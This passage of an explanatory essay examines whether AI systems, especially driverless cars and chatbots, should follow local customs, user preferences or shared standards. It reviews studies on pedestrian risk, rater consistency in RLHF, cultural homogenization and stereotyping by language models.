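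In one scenario, a friend at a market in Brazil waves the actor to the front of a queue. The benchmark treats going ahead as the Brazilian custom and waiting in place as the personal preference. Between 83% and 100% of participants would have waited in place, but the models on average chose that option at most 20% of the time. Going ahead would also make the strangers in the queue wait longer, which the friend's invitation doesn't take into account.

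### Who pays for a faster ride

A pedestrian is in the same position as those strangers but has much more to lose. When a passenger asks a car to hurry, the passenger saves time and the pedestrian has a smaller margin of safety without having chosen it. This is the main objection to letting a car follow the preferences of the person it serves, and it refutes the claim that nobody loses.

The design of *Drive My Way* shows how this can happen. Besides learning a driver's long-term habits, the car takes spoken-style instructions such as "I'm late for work". Its reward for responding to them is

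R = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

where the three weights depend on the instruction. The safety term is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and that threshold depends on the instruction too. Suppose a cautious instruction sets it at 3 seconds and a hurried one at 2. A car that leaves 2.5 seconds earns no safety reward under the first instruction and the full reward under the second, although the person in front of it is in the same danger. Wang and colleagues had a language model propose the weights and thresholds within fixed bounds, and experts then reviewed them. Nobody represented the pedestrian.

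In simulated tests, a car instructed to drive aggressively averaged 7.7 meters per second, compared with 6.2 when instructed to drive conservatively, and kept 26 meters from the vehicle ahead instead of 30. It completed 67.4% of routes instead of 71.6%, which means about 15% more failures. This increase makes it hard to treat driving style as a matter of taste, although a failed route does not necessarily mean that a pedestrian was injured.

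Another version of the model kept the three weights fixed. Its success rate was 71% under both kinds of instruction, but its average speed was also nearly the same, at 7.9 and 7.8 meters per second. Much of the car's apparent responsiveness may therefore have come from trading safety against speed.

European regulators face the same problem with cars already on sale. Tesla's driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a human supervises. The European version has a "Speed Offset" setting that lets the driver choose a speed above the legal limit (Claims Journal, 2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organization, objects to the function in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) and has asked EU governments to reject it.

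In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to reduce how far its FSD system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Where the limit is 50 kilometers per hour, that lowers the maximum speed from 75 to 55. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 65 meters to stop from 75 kilometers per hour and 37 meters from 55. EU member states may vote on the system on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

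According to InsideEVs, Tesla defends the system by saying that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. An Estonian official similarly justified approving it on the grounds that the driver remains responsible. But the driver's responsibility determines who answers for a crash and doesn't shorten the car's stopping distance. In a driverless taxi, the passenger isn't supervising the car.

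The Tesla owner at Electrek made a better argument, that nobody wants a car doing exactly 50 when the traffic around it is doing 60. But like the safety consultant's case for matching the speed of traffic, this is a reason for the car to respond to the cars around it, whatever speed the passenger likes.

### How much personalization survives

Gârbacea anticipates the problem and proposes bounded personalization in the position paper. Under this approach, an agent may adapt behavior that mainly affects the user, such as tone, length and format. Behavior that affects others, such as spreading misinformation or causing harm, should follow universal rules. Value-laden topics fall in between, and an agent may adapt on them only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what it has learned about them.

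For a chatbot that explains things to its user, this leaves plenty to personalize. Personalization still has risks. A system that can predict what a user will find convincing can manipulate that user, and one that satisfies all of a user's current tastes may discourage new ones. These risks are reasons to give the user control, but they don't justify replacing that user's taste with the average user's.

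When the chatbot writes to someone else, its tone affects more than the user. Borah and colleagues mention a user who values honesty and asks whether to correct a coworker publicly in a place where people expect indirect criticism. The coworker would be the one embarrassed. A good assistant could explain how the correction is likely to come across and still help the user make it, since adults are free to be blunt. It shouldn't hide the local norm just because the user prefers not to follow it.

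Much less of a car's behavior affects only its passenger. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a controller that learns how much weight to give speed, acceleration and motion sickness for each simulated passenger. For one of them, "Alice", at least 86% of the weight went to speed. For another, "Bob", motion sickness got the largest weight in two of three tests. Bob's nausea affects only him, and the car can usually relieve it by braking earlier and more gently. Alice's speed affects everyone she passes, but the controller treats both simply as passenger preferences.

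The passenger can safely decide the temperature, the conversation and usually the route. A request to leave more room is nearly always acceptable too, although it may delay the drivers behind. A request to leave less room is acceptable only if the shorter gap would still be safe enough for any other passenger. Engineers could program the car to exclude every maneuver that puts others at more than an agreed risk, such as the ε in the safe-gap rule, and then choose the passenger's favorite from the rest. Including safety as one term in a weighted sum doesn't enforce that limit, because a large enough weight on speed can outweigh it.

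Gârbacea's two main categories also leave out local custom. Honking affects other people, so the passenger shouldn't decide how often the car honks. But it falls mostly within a community's moral free space, so it doesn't need a universal rule. The same is true of many other driving manners.

### Visitors

A visitor's habits are ones that people expected back home. In the human study, people said they would follow custom more often in a distant country than at home, and abroad they followed it more often than they thought appropriate conduct required. The models were more lenient toward outsiders, and allowed personal preferences least often when the actor was a local. Both attitudes can be polite, since a considerate guest tries to follow the custom and a considerate host doesn't insist on it. But a chatbot advising the guest has no right to waive the custom on the host's behalf.

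A visitor in a driverless taxi can use their own language and choose a temperature they find comfortable. But the car should merge as local drivers expect, because those drivers can't tell where the visitor comes from. If the merging frightens the visitor, the car can leave more room or take a quieter road.

Visitors on foot are harder to accommodate, because the car serves someone else and can't ask them anything. In the earlier coordination game, the car should drive on only if the chance of a pedestrian stepping out is below about 1%. Suppose that residents step out 0.5% of the time, while visitors from a town where cars always stop do so 95% of the time. If 2% of the pedestrians are such visitors, the overall chance is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 95%, or about 2.4%, and the car should wait. Even one visitor in every 150 pedestrians raises the overall chance to about 1.1%, which is above the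 threshold. Near a station or a hotel, the car should therefore be ready to stop even if residents rarely step out.

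## Whether conduct and ratings show what people prefer

All four answers assume that developers can find out what people prefer, usually by looking at how people behave or by asking raters to judge behavior. Conduct can be a misleading guide to preferences, although it seems more solid evidence than ratings because a driver who waits for a longer gap loses time. People may drive boldly because the police rarely stop anyone, because the road is crowded or because everyone else does it, and still wish that traffic were calmer. The share of Japanese drivers who stop at crosswalks rose steeply within ten years, but it seems unlikely that about half of the country's drivers changed their minds about pedestrians in that time.

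### Diplomats' parking tickets

To separate habits from incentives, researchers need people from many countries who use the same streets and face the same penalties. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied such a group, United Nations diplomats in New York. Nearly nine in ten missions were within a mile of the UN complex, so their staff faced similar parking conditions. Diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines until October 2002, when the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. In about five years, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid.

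Fisman and Miguel counted the unpaid tickets for 149 countries and compared them with an index of corruption in each home country, on which higher scores mean more corruption:

| Home country | Corruption index, 1998 | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
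| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Japan | −1.16 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to leave more parking tickets unpaid. The statistical model predicts about 80% fewer unpaid tickets at Norway's corruption score than at Nigeria's. *Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) ‘Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement’* (Albergaria and Fávero, 2017) confirmed the findings with models designed for data that contain many zeros. But individual countries often don't fit the pattern. Kuwait and Japan have nearly the same corruption score but very different numbers of unpaid tickets. The simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18, which would account for about 3% of the variation.

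Enforcement had a much larger effect. It cut unpaid violations by more than 98%, to about one-eightieth of their previous level, while the difference between Nigeria's score and Norway's corresponds to a fall to one-fifth. Some diplomats may have started paying their tickets instead of parking legally, but when Fisman and Miguel included paid tickets, their model still implied a fall of about 97%.

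The diplomats presumably wanted convenient parking as much in 2003 as in 2001, but the consequences of parking illegally had changed. Habits from home still mattered under enforcement. The link between violations and corruption in the diplomats' home countries was about as strong as before in proportional terms, but there were so few violations by then that it made little practical difference.

The home country's influence on how diplomats parked may not reflect what they themselves valued. Some may have parked legally because they feared embarrassment or punishment at home, and Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that the tickets would then measure the home country's norms instead of personal values. They found little evidence of such sanctions. The habits diplomats brought from home also weakened over time. Violations increased the longer they stayed in New York, with the fastest proportional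 increase among those from the least corrupt countries, though from a very low level.

Alvarez-Franco and Restrepo-Tobón (2019), in *Law abiding diplomats*, found a similar pattern among embassies in Washington, where diplomats left over 7,000 tickets unpaid between 1997 and 2011. But they think the tickets show disregard for ordinary rules, and doubt that they measure corruption, since the embassy is liable for the fines and the diplomat may gain nothing personally. Researchers can therefore agree about what diplomats did and still disagree about why they did it.

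If engineers train a car on traffic recorded in a city where nobody enforces the speed limit, the recordings show how people drive without enforcement. They can't show whether those drivers would vote for speed cameras. Engineers who made the car copy that driving would be treating an effect of weak policing as part of the local culture.

### Driving and being driven

Learning from one person's driving avoids some of these problems, because the car copies only the person it serves. *Drive My Way* used this approach, which assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive.

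Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that assumption on 15 students. Each student drove a simulated route and later rode as a passenger under four automated driving styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks so that the students wouldn't recognize their own driving. The students typically preferred a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs, but that belief had little to do with how they had driven.

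The sample was tiny, but a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also casts doubt on the assumption. Most participants preferred a passive style that adjusted to oncoming traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. Fewer than half clearly noticed general differences between the styles, so an instruction such as "drive like me" may be a poor guide to what a passenger will enjoy.

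Tolbert and Nojoumian (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*, surveyed 52 people in the United States, 64 in Germany and 41 in Panama with 57 questions in English, German and Spanish. From the answers they calculated how aggressively each person drove and how aggressively that person wanted a self-driving car to drive, both on a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). Across the three countries, people wanted the car to drive more cautiously than they did. The difference was also statistically significant within Germany and within Panama.

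People in Panama described their own driving as more cautious than people in the other two countries did, and they also wanted more cautious cars. Tolbert and Nojoumian conclude that developers should adapt cars to regional expectations. But 41 people in Panama is a small sample for that conclusion, especially since the researchers recruited partly through local networks. The self-ratings may also be inaccurate, since the students in the earlier experiment were poor judges of their own driving style. Tolbert and Nojoumian suggest that worse roads may explain some of the difference, in which case people in Panama might want less cautious cars if their roads were better.

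Not everyone prefers a cautious car. Tolbert and Nojoumian cite a study by Dettmann and colleagues in which younger drivers preferred a style like their own and older drivers preferred a more aggressive one. In Tolbert and Nojoumian's own survey, people who trusted AI more wanted a more aggressive car, closer to how they drove. People may therefore want a cautious car partly because they doubt the machine, and that doubt could fade with experience.

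### What raters believe about the car

Using ratings avoids the assumption that people prefer the way they themselves act. Someone who drives aggressively can still rate a gentle merge higher than an aggressive one. But ratings can also be affected by doubts about the machine.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. A rater who watches a car drive the cliff road perfectly may still prefer the longer road, because the car might slip next time. Suppose the time saved on the cliff road is worth 10 points and a fall loses 1,000. The cliff road is then better only if the chance of a fall is below 1%. Two raters who agree on both values will disagree about which road is better if one puts the chance at 0.1% and the other at 5%.

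Their preference model keeps the form of the Bradley–Terry formula but scores each action by how good it would be if the agent then drove as the rater expects. In the coordination game, a rating depended on predictions about pedestrians, and here it also depends on predictions about the car.

To test this, the researchers showed people pairs of simulated driving videos. Every video showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for mistakes. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. After attention checks and random removals to equalize the groups, 46 people remained in each.

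People who had seen the crash chose the safer driving more often than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more safety-minded about 31 percentage points more often than the other would. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The study shows that a single video can shift ratings, but not how much ordinary ratings would change if raters knew the car well.

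Differences in raters' experience with a technology could easily make countries appear to have different values when they don't. If driverless taxis are common in one country and known mainly from crash reports in another, raters in the second may prefer that the cars merge more slowly, even if both groups weigh time and danger identically. Developers could reduce this problem by showing all raters a representative sample of the car's current driving, including its mistakes. Dandekar and colleagues recommend this and warn that someone could manipulate the ratings by choosing the sample selectively.

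Accurate beliefs usually helped in their simulations as well. They trained an agent to cross a small grid with cliffs while a fixed share of its moves were random. When half of its moves were random, ratings that took this into account led to an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for ratings that assumed a flawless agent. But at a 10% error rate, the ratings that assumed a flawless agent led to the better score, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

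### Asking the same person twice

If a rating expresses a settled preference, the same person should give roughly the same rating when asked again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check this before deciding how to combine ratings. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Others form an opinion on the spot, and the wording or order of the questions can affect it.

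Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. Most differences were smaller. For pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of the rating pairs differed by 15 points or less, and 17% by more than 30.

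Researchers classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task and only 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 cases involved large differences, so these proportions don't describe ratings in general. A PRISM score may also have depended on the other replies the rater saw at the time.

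For raters who never saw the same item twice, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio. They sorted the harmful requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and computed for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random group of the same rater's scores

If a rater's scores have a variance of 300 within a theme and 900 in random groups of the same size, the ratio is 0.33, which suggests that the rater treats the theme in a distinctive way. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. Raters with ratios below the median judged requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did. When the researchers removed the high-ratio raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

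The ratio has a serious weakness, because requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A careful rater who gave 95 to a request for methods of self-harm and 10 to a question about how to prevent it would have a higher variance within the theme than someone who gave both 95. Some raters may therefore have low ratios because they condemn everything on a theme, which would also explain why raters with low ratios gave higher harm scores. In driving, a rater who approved of slow passes at a crosswalk and condemned fast ones could look inconsistent in the same way. The comparisons of identical and equivalent items are better evidence.

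Unstable answers would distort comparisons between countries even if they were purely random. Suppose 80% of people with an opinion prefer that the car wait at the crosswalk. If everyone has an opinion, the reward model scores waiting 1.39 points higher than not waiting. If 40% of raters have no opinion and choose at random, waiting gets 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the choices, and the difference falls to 0.75 points. Developers might conclude that people in a country with many such raters cared less about waiting, although those with an opinion were just as likely to prefer it.

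Random answers can only weaken a majority, but a bias that many raters share can reverse it. If the 40% without an opinion are tired and all choose driving on because that video is shorter, waiting gets only 48% of the choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, in which case collecting more ratings wouldn't help. The paper proposes ways to test this idea but doesn't measure the effect. If a company used a different contractor in each country, it could mistake a difference in working conditions for a difference in culture.

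Repeating some items is a cheap first check on whether raters answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. But repeating items can't reveal that raters understand a question differently from one another if each rater's understanding stays the same. If raters in one country take "better driving" to mean smoother driving and raters in another take it to mean more courteous driving, both groups may answer consistently, and developers would mistake the difference in interpretation for a difference in preferences.

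### The reasons behind a choice

A stable preference can still rest on something other than values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, examined the explanations PRISM raters wrote for their choices in conversations about values or controversial topics. A language model sorted the explanations by the reasons they gave, and a single explanation could give several. Only 11.4% explicitly mentioned agreement with the response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy and 17.4% fluency.

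Raters mentioned values in 11.4% of their explanations for choosing one response over another. The share was 5.7% in the quarter of cases where the two responses' values were most alike, 15.5% in the next quarter, 13.9% in the third, and 10.4% where the values differed most. Larger differences in values therefore did not consistently lead to more mentions. People don't always state their reasons, and someone may call a response helpful because it fits their values, so 11.4% probably underestimates how often values matter. Even so, because so few explanations mentioned values, a choice between two responses is weak evidence of a cultural value unless the rater explains it.

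Yao and colleagues built their own dataset, Re3Culture, to collect more direct evidence. They recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose questions they considered realistic and important in their culture, ranked the values relevant to each one and wrote an answer. They did this once for themselves and once for what they thought their community expected, much like the two questions in the PACT study.

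The rankings revealed differences that the answers alone would have hidden. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. They might well disagree about a true report that caused panic. Similarly, two raters might both want a car to wait at a crosswalk, one because the law requires it and the other because the pedestrian is elderly. They would disagree if the pedestrian were young or the law changed.

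Asking people about their general values doesn't solve the problem. Yao and colleagues used each participant's answers to a standard values questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a specific situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but far below it in questions about personal life choices. A questionnaire on whether people in a country value caution would therefore reveal little about how they want a car to merge, so developers would have to ask them about merging and the reasons for their answers.

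### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target, so measuring them better isn't enough. People form preferences from values and reasons, and may adapt them to whatever is available. Someone who has never seen a car stop at a crosswalk may not think to want it, and an accurate survey would record that resignation as a preference.

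"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should be aligned with normative standards suited to its social role instead of with people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A general assistant, for example, should learn what its user wants and respect the user's choices, as a good assistant would, but it might refuse a request to harm someone else.

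Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in much of RLHF, raters already judge how well each response meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than report which response they would enjoy more. Their ratings are therefore evidence about that standard. Developers of driverless cars could likewise ask raters "Which of these would a good driver do here?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" The car's role would resemble that of a hired driver, who owes the passenger a comfortable and reasonably quick trip but also has duties to everyone else on the road.

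This would settle some disputes. A passenger's preference for speed would count only as far as a good driver could accommodate it, and a local habit of speeding would not count merely because it was common. It would also change how developers combine ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose raters from the people most exposed to a harm, or, when disagreement is serious, to follow whoever objects most strongly. At a crosswalk, that would give pedestrians more say than drivers.

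Some regional differences in conduct would also turn out to rest on a shared standard. British and German drivers expect different things of a car joining a motorway, but both could agree that a good driver merges in the way others find easiest to predict. To apply that standard, the car needs only to detect which country it is in.

Other disagreements would remain. People in two towns may both say that a good driver is considerate, but differ on how long a driver should hold up the cars behind for someone who is still standing at the curb. They then disagree about what the standard means rather than about the ratings. That may be easier to deal with, because people have to give reasons. "Nobody stops here" is a poor reason for thinking that pedestrians ought to wait, even though it is a good reason to predict that they will.

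Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect different AI systems to follow different standards, so each region could have its own. But the people negotiating those standards would still bring their present preferences. If pedestrians who have always had to wait for a break in the traffic say that a good driver keeps going, giving them the most influence over the standard would not by itself lead to cars that stop for them.

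## What one rater pool's norms cost, and what localizing costs

Careful ratings are expensive, and few developers will collect them in every country. It is cheaper to train an agent on one rater pool and use it everywhere, but this risks homogenization, the loss of variety when developers apply one group's norms to everyone. The alternative is localization, which means adapting an agent's behavior to each place's norms, and it has other risks.

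A setting based on local raters is typically more accurate than a foreign one only if there are enough raters to make the sampling error smaller than the difference between the countries. Suppose the waiting gap that suits a country is 0.4 seconds longer than the one a foreign rater pool prefers, about the difference between the Tokyo and Saarbrücken participants who had let more than five gaps pass. A developer who uses the foreign setting is off by 0.4 seconds. One who averages the answers of n local raters instead typically makes a sampling error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of individual answers. If s is 2 seconds (an invented figure), five raters leave an error of 0.89 seconds, which is worse than using the foreign setting. Twenty-five raters reduce it to 0.4 seconds and a hundred to 0.2. If the countries differed by one second, four local raters would be enough to match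 the foreign setting's accuracy.

Developers can also blend the two settings. The weight on the local average that gives the smallest expected squared error is

w = d² / (d² + s²/n)

where d is the difference between the country and the pool. In this example, w is 17% with five local raters and 80% with a hundred. Nobody knows d in advance, but developers can estimate its usual size from countries where they have plenty of ratings.

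The formula treats errors in both directions as equally bad, but a car that waits for too long a gap wastes time, while one that accepts too short a gap may make somebody brake or jump back. An agent also needs many settings, and having 25 raters for each of a thousand situations means collecting 25,000 ratings per country.

### Dialects and opinions in older chatbots

Researchers have measured the effects of a narrow rater pool mostly on language models. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared small open models before and after the training that turned them into chatbots. In one test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English, and had to guess the secret word. Before the training, accuracy was about 5% or 8%, depending on the model, and nearly the same for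 all three groups. In one case, fine-tuning on example answers raised accuracy by 36.3 percentage points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English, which widened the largest gap between dialects from about 1 point to 17.1.

Training also moved the models' answers to 245 opinion survey questions closer to those of Americans relative to those of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to those of people in Brazil, Germany and Australia.

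It is less clear that raters caused these changes. Most of the dialect gap appeared during fine-tuning on example answers, before the models learned from any preferences. Three of the four chatbots then learned from GPT-4's ratings instead of people's. One reward model scored 99.4% of other countries below the United States, but the bias did not seem to reach the chatbot trained with it. The training also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested. These models date from 2023, so the figures are an early measurement of the problem.

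### Where cultural material drops out of training

The prompts matter as much as the raters, because raters can't express a preference about a custom that never comes up. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets for cultural content, such as food, holidays, social customs and group preferences. About 65% of the items in a large collection of web text contained cultural content, compared with 12% in a dataset of example instructions, 18% in a dataset for preference alignment and 0.8% in one for training models to reason.

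Sahu and colleagues describe this as a consistent decline, but the share rises between the second and third of those figures. The comparison also exaggerates the first drop, because the tagger read whole web documents but only the prompts in the later datasets. The researchers also sampled web text equally from every language except English, which overrepresents small languages. The tagger agreed only moderately with human majorities on cultural content, scoring 0.11 to 0.61 depending on the language, where 1 is perfect agreement.

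Much of the decline comes from mathematics, which made up 42% of the tagged instructions and rarely involves culture. But the share also fell within the arts and humanities, from 88% in web text to 49% in the instructions and 36% in the preference data. The decline isn't inevitable, since the share was 50% in PRISM and 68% in Aya, two datasets that international groups of contributors wrote for later stages of training.

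### Indian writers and American suggestions

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) shows that a model with Western habits can change how its users write. The experiment included 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English, about a favorite food, a favorite public figure, a favorite festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered 65 of the participants suggestions as they typed. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas.

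With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A simple classifier could identify a writer's country 90.6% of the time when writers had no suggestions and 83.5% when they did. For the leave requests, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Those emails mentioned no festivals or national dishes, so the suggestions must have changed people's phrasing. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small.

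With suggestions, the Indian participants finished 35% faster and the Americans 30% faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions, however, and gained less speed from each one. Some may think the time saved is worth a blander email.

The suggestions also made writers within each country more alike, so some of the convergence between countries came from all the writing becoming more similar. They barely affected the choice of festival. Among Indian participants, 3 of 24 wrote about Christmas without suggestions and 5 of 36 did with them. Agarwal and colleagues compared one model with no model, so their study can't isolate the effect of the rater pool. That would require comparing two models that differed only in who had rated their answers.

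### The 550 raters who mostly agreed

A single pool would do little harm if people everywhere judged alike, and one large study found considerable agreement. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected over 23,000 judgments from 550 raters. The 2,262 dilemmas included whether to book a cheap trip to Iceland in the next five minutes, before checking one's savings. Ten people chose the better action in each. The researchers then calculated how often each group favored the action that expressed a given trait:

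| Trait | United States | England | Other nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% |

Men and women gave similar answers, and age groups differed only slightly. For dilemmas like these, a company probably doesn't need separate models for Boston and Birmingham.

The table can't settle the matter for other countries. People from outside the United States and England gave only about 7% of the ratings, and the table groups them together, so differences between their countries could cancel out. Averages can also hide disagreement between the two main groups. If Americans favored speaking up in one dilemma and keeping quiet in another, and English raters did the reverse, both groups would score 50%. Taubenfeld and colleagues call for more varied raters. Their dilemmas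 also concern personal advice, which is a poor guide to how people judge a merge.

The same study found that models can make advice more uniform, a problem that has little to do with nationality. When the raters were evenly divided, a model sampled repeatedly still favored one action more than 91% of the time, on average. Ten models of different families agreed with each other at least 83% of the time, whereas ten coin tosses would agree about 62% of the time. The models had to pick one option, so the figures apply to users who insist on an answer. Many of those users would get the same advice on questions that divide their neighbors.

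### Judges that ignore culture

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to test other models. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, examined whether these model judges notice cultural differences. For each of 12 countries, they recruited five annotators with ties to that country, and each annotator read 31 short scenarios. In one, an AI rejects a folk explanation for an illness but helps to record a visit connected with it, and the annotators answer yes, partially or no to whether the AI has reinforced a delusion.

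The scenarios tested 11 general questions, and the majority answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one. Ayad and colleagues report opposite answers on four, but a chart in their paper indicates wider disagreement, with eight questions drawing all three answers. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge they chose for their main tests, matched the human majority 67.7% of the time. The judges tended to give the answer most common across countries and adjusted too little where a country differed.

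These results need caution because each country had only five annotators, a sample so small that it would often deserve little weight under the earlier formula. Agreement within countries was also low, at 0.28 overall on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. Each country's annotators also read their own version of the scenarios, written by a language model, so their answers may differ because the stories did. The study gives good reason to doubt a judge that treats one verdict as correct for everybody, but much weaker evidence that nationality explains the disagreement.

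### Imported driving

No field study appears to have measured how traffic responds when a car that learned from one country's drivers drives in another, perhaps because there have been few places to study this. The Star's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026) reported that driverless taxis were only just appearing in the city that June. Wayve's tests in 90 cities didn't measure whether other drivers honked, braked or pulled around its cars.

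Lu and colleagues' recordings offer an indirect test. When they ran their German driving model in American traffic without adapting it, it came close to the average speed of the most cautious third of drivers, but it accelerated at 0.6 m/s² where those drivers had accelerated at 1.1. Refitting the model's 12 weights raised its acceleration to 1.0. A car that accelerates about half as hard as even the cautious locals would probably annoy people at a junction. But the unadapted model's overall acceleration error was slightly smaller than the refitted model's, at 0.40 m/s² compared with 0.46, so even this evidence is mixed. The test is also limited because recorded drivers can't react to the model.

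The best data on rear-end collisions come from driverless cars in their home country. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analyzed American reports of rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human-driven vehicles, the two are equally common.

That ratio can arise in two ways. Suppose that over some distance, human-driven cars hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and are hit from behind 100 times. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet would have a ratio of 0.12 if it hit others 12 times and was hit 100 times, or if it hit others 24 times and was hit 200 times, perhaps because it brakes when the drivers behind don't expect it to. Jang found no sign that unexpected stopping explains the pattern, since driverless cars were standing still in 52% of these crashes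 and human-driven ones in 65%. The ratio also doesn't mean that driverless cars crash more. Jang cites a study by Teoh and colleagues in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

There is even less evidence on blocked traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, behind another vehicle. In 120 runs it never hit the vehicle, but it always stayed more than three seconds behind while cruising. If every car on a busy road did this, a lane could carry at most 1,200 cars an hour, half as many as with gaps of 1.5 seconds. A few such cars would reduce capacity much less, and other drivers might fill the space in front of them.

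Pedestrians could also misjudge what an imported car will do, and the car could wrongly predict their behavior. So far the evidence comes from the virtual streets in Alcalá, Sydney, Saarbrücken and Tokyo, where mistakes carry no risk of injury.

### When localizing becomes stereotyping

Telling an agent the user's country can make it stereotype more. In their main tests, Ayad and colleagues scored 13 models for implicit stereotyping from 1 to 10, with and without a country in the scenario. GPT-4o's average rose from 2.89 without a country to 5.45 across the 12 countries. Two Claude models also stereotyped reliably more, though their scores stayed low. The other ten models showed no clear change. An AI judge gave the scores, and the averages without a country come from nine conversations per model, so the size of GPT-4o's increase is uncertain.

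A subtler form appeared in the writing experiment. When an Indian participant began writing about biryani, GPT-4o adapted its suggestions to the dish, but they sounded like a tourist brochure, with phrases about its "rich flavors and spices". A participant writing without suggestions described cooking it in the Malabar style and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney.

A national setting most disadvantages people who differ from their country's majority. Many pedestrians in the Tokyo experiment, for example, accepted short gaps in traffic, so a car designed on the assumption that everyone in Japan waits for a long one would often be unprepared for them.

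### Habits that a local fleet could preserve

An automated fleet that copies a dangerous local habit helps sustain it, as in the earlier calculation for Japan, and more so if human drivers imitate the machines. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) put 63 people in a driving simulator and found that the share of automated trucks affected how much room they left ahead. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study likewise picked up phrasing from a machine.

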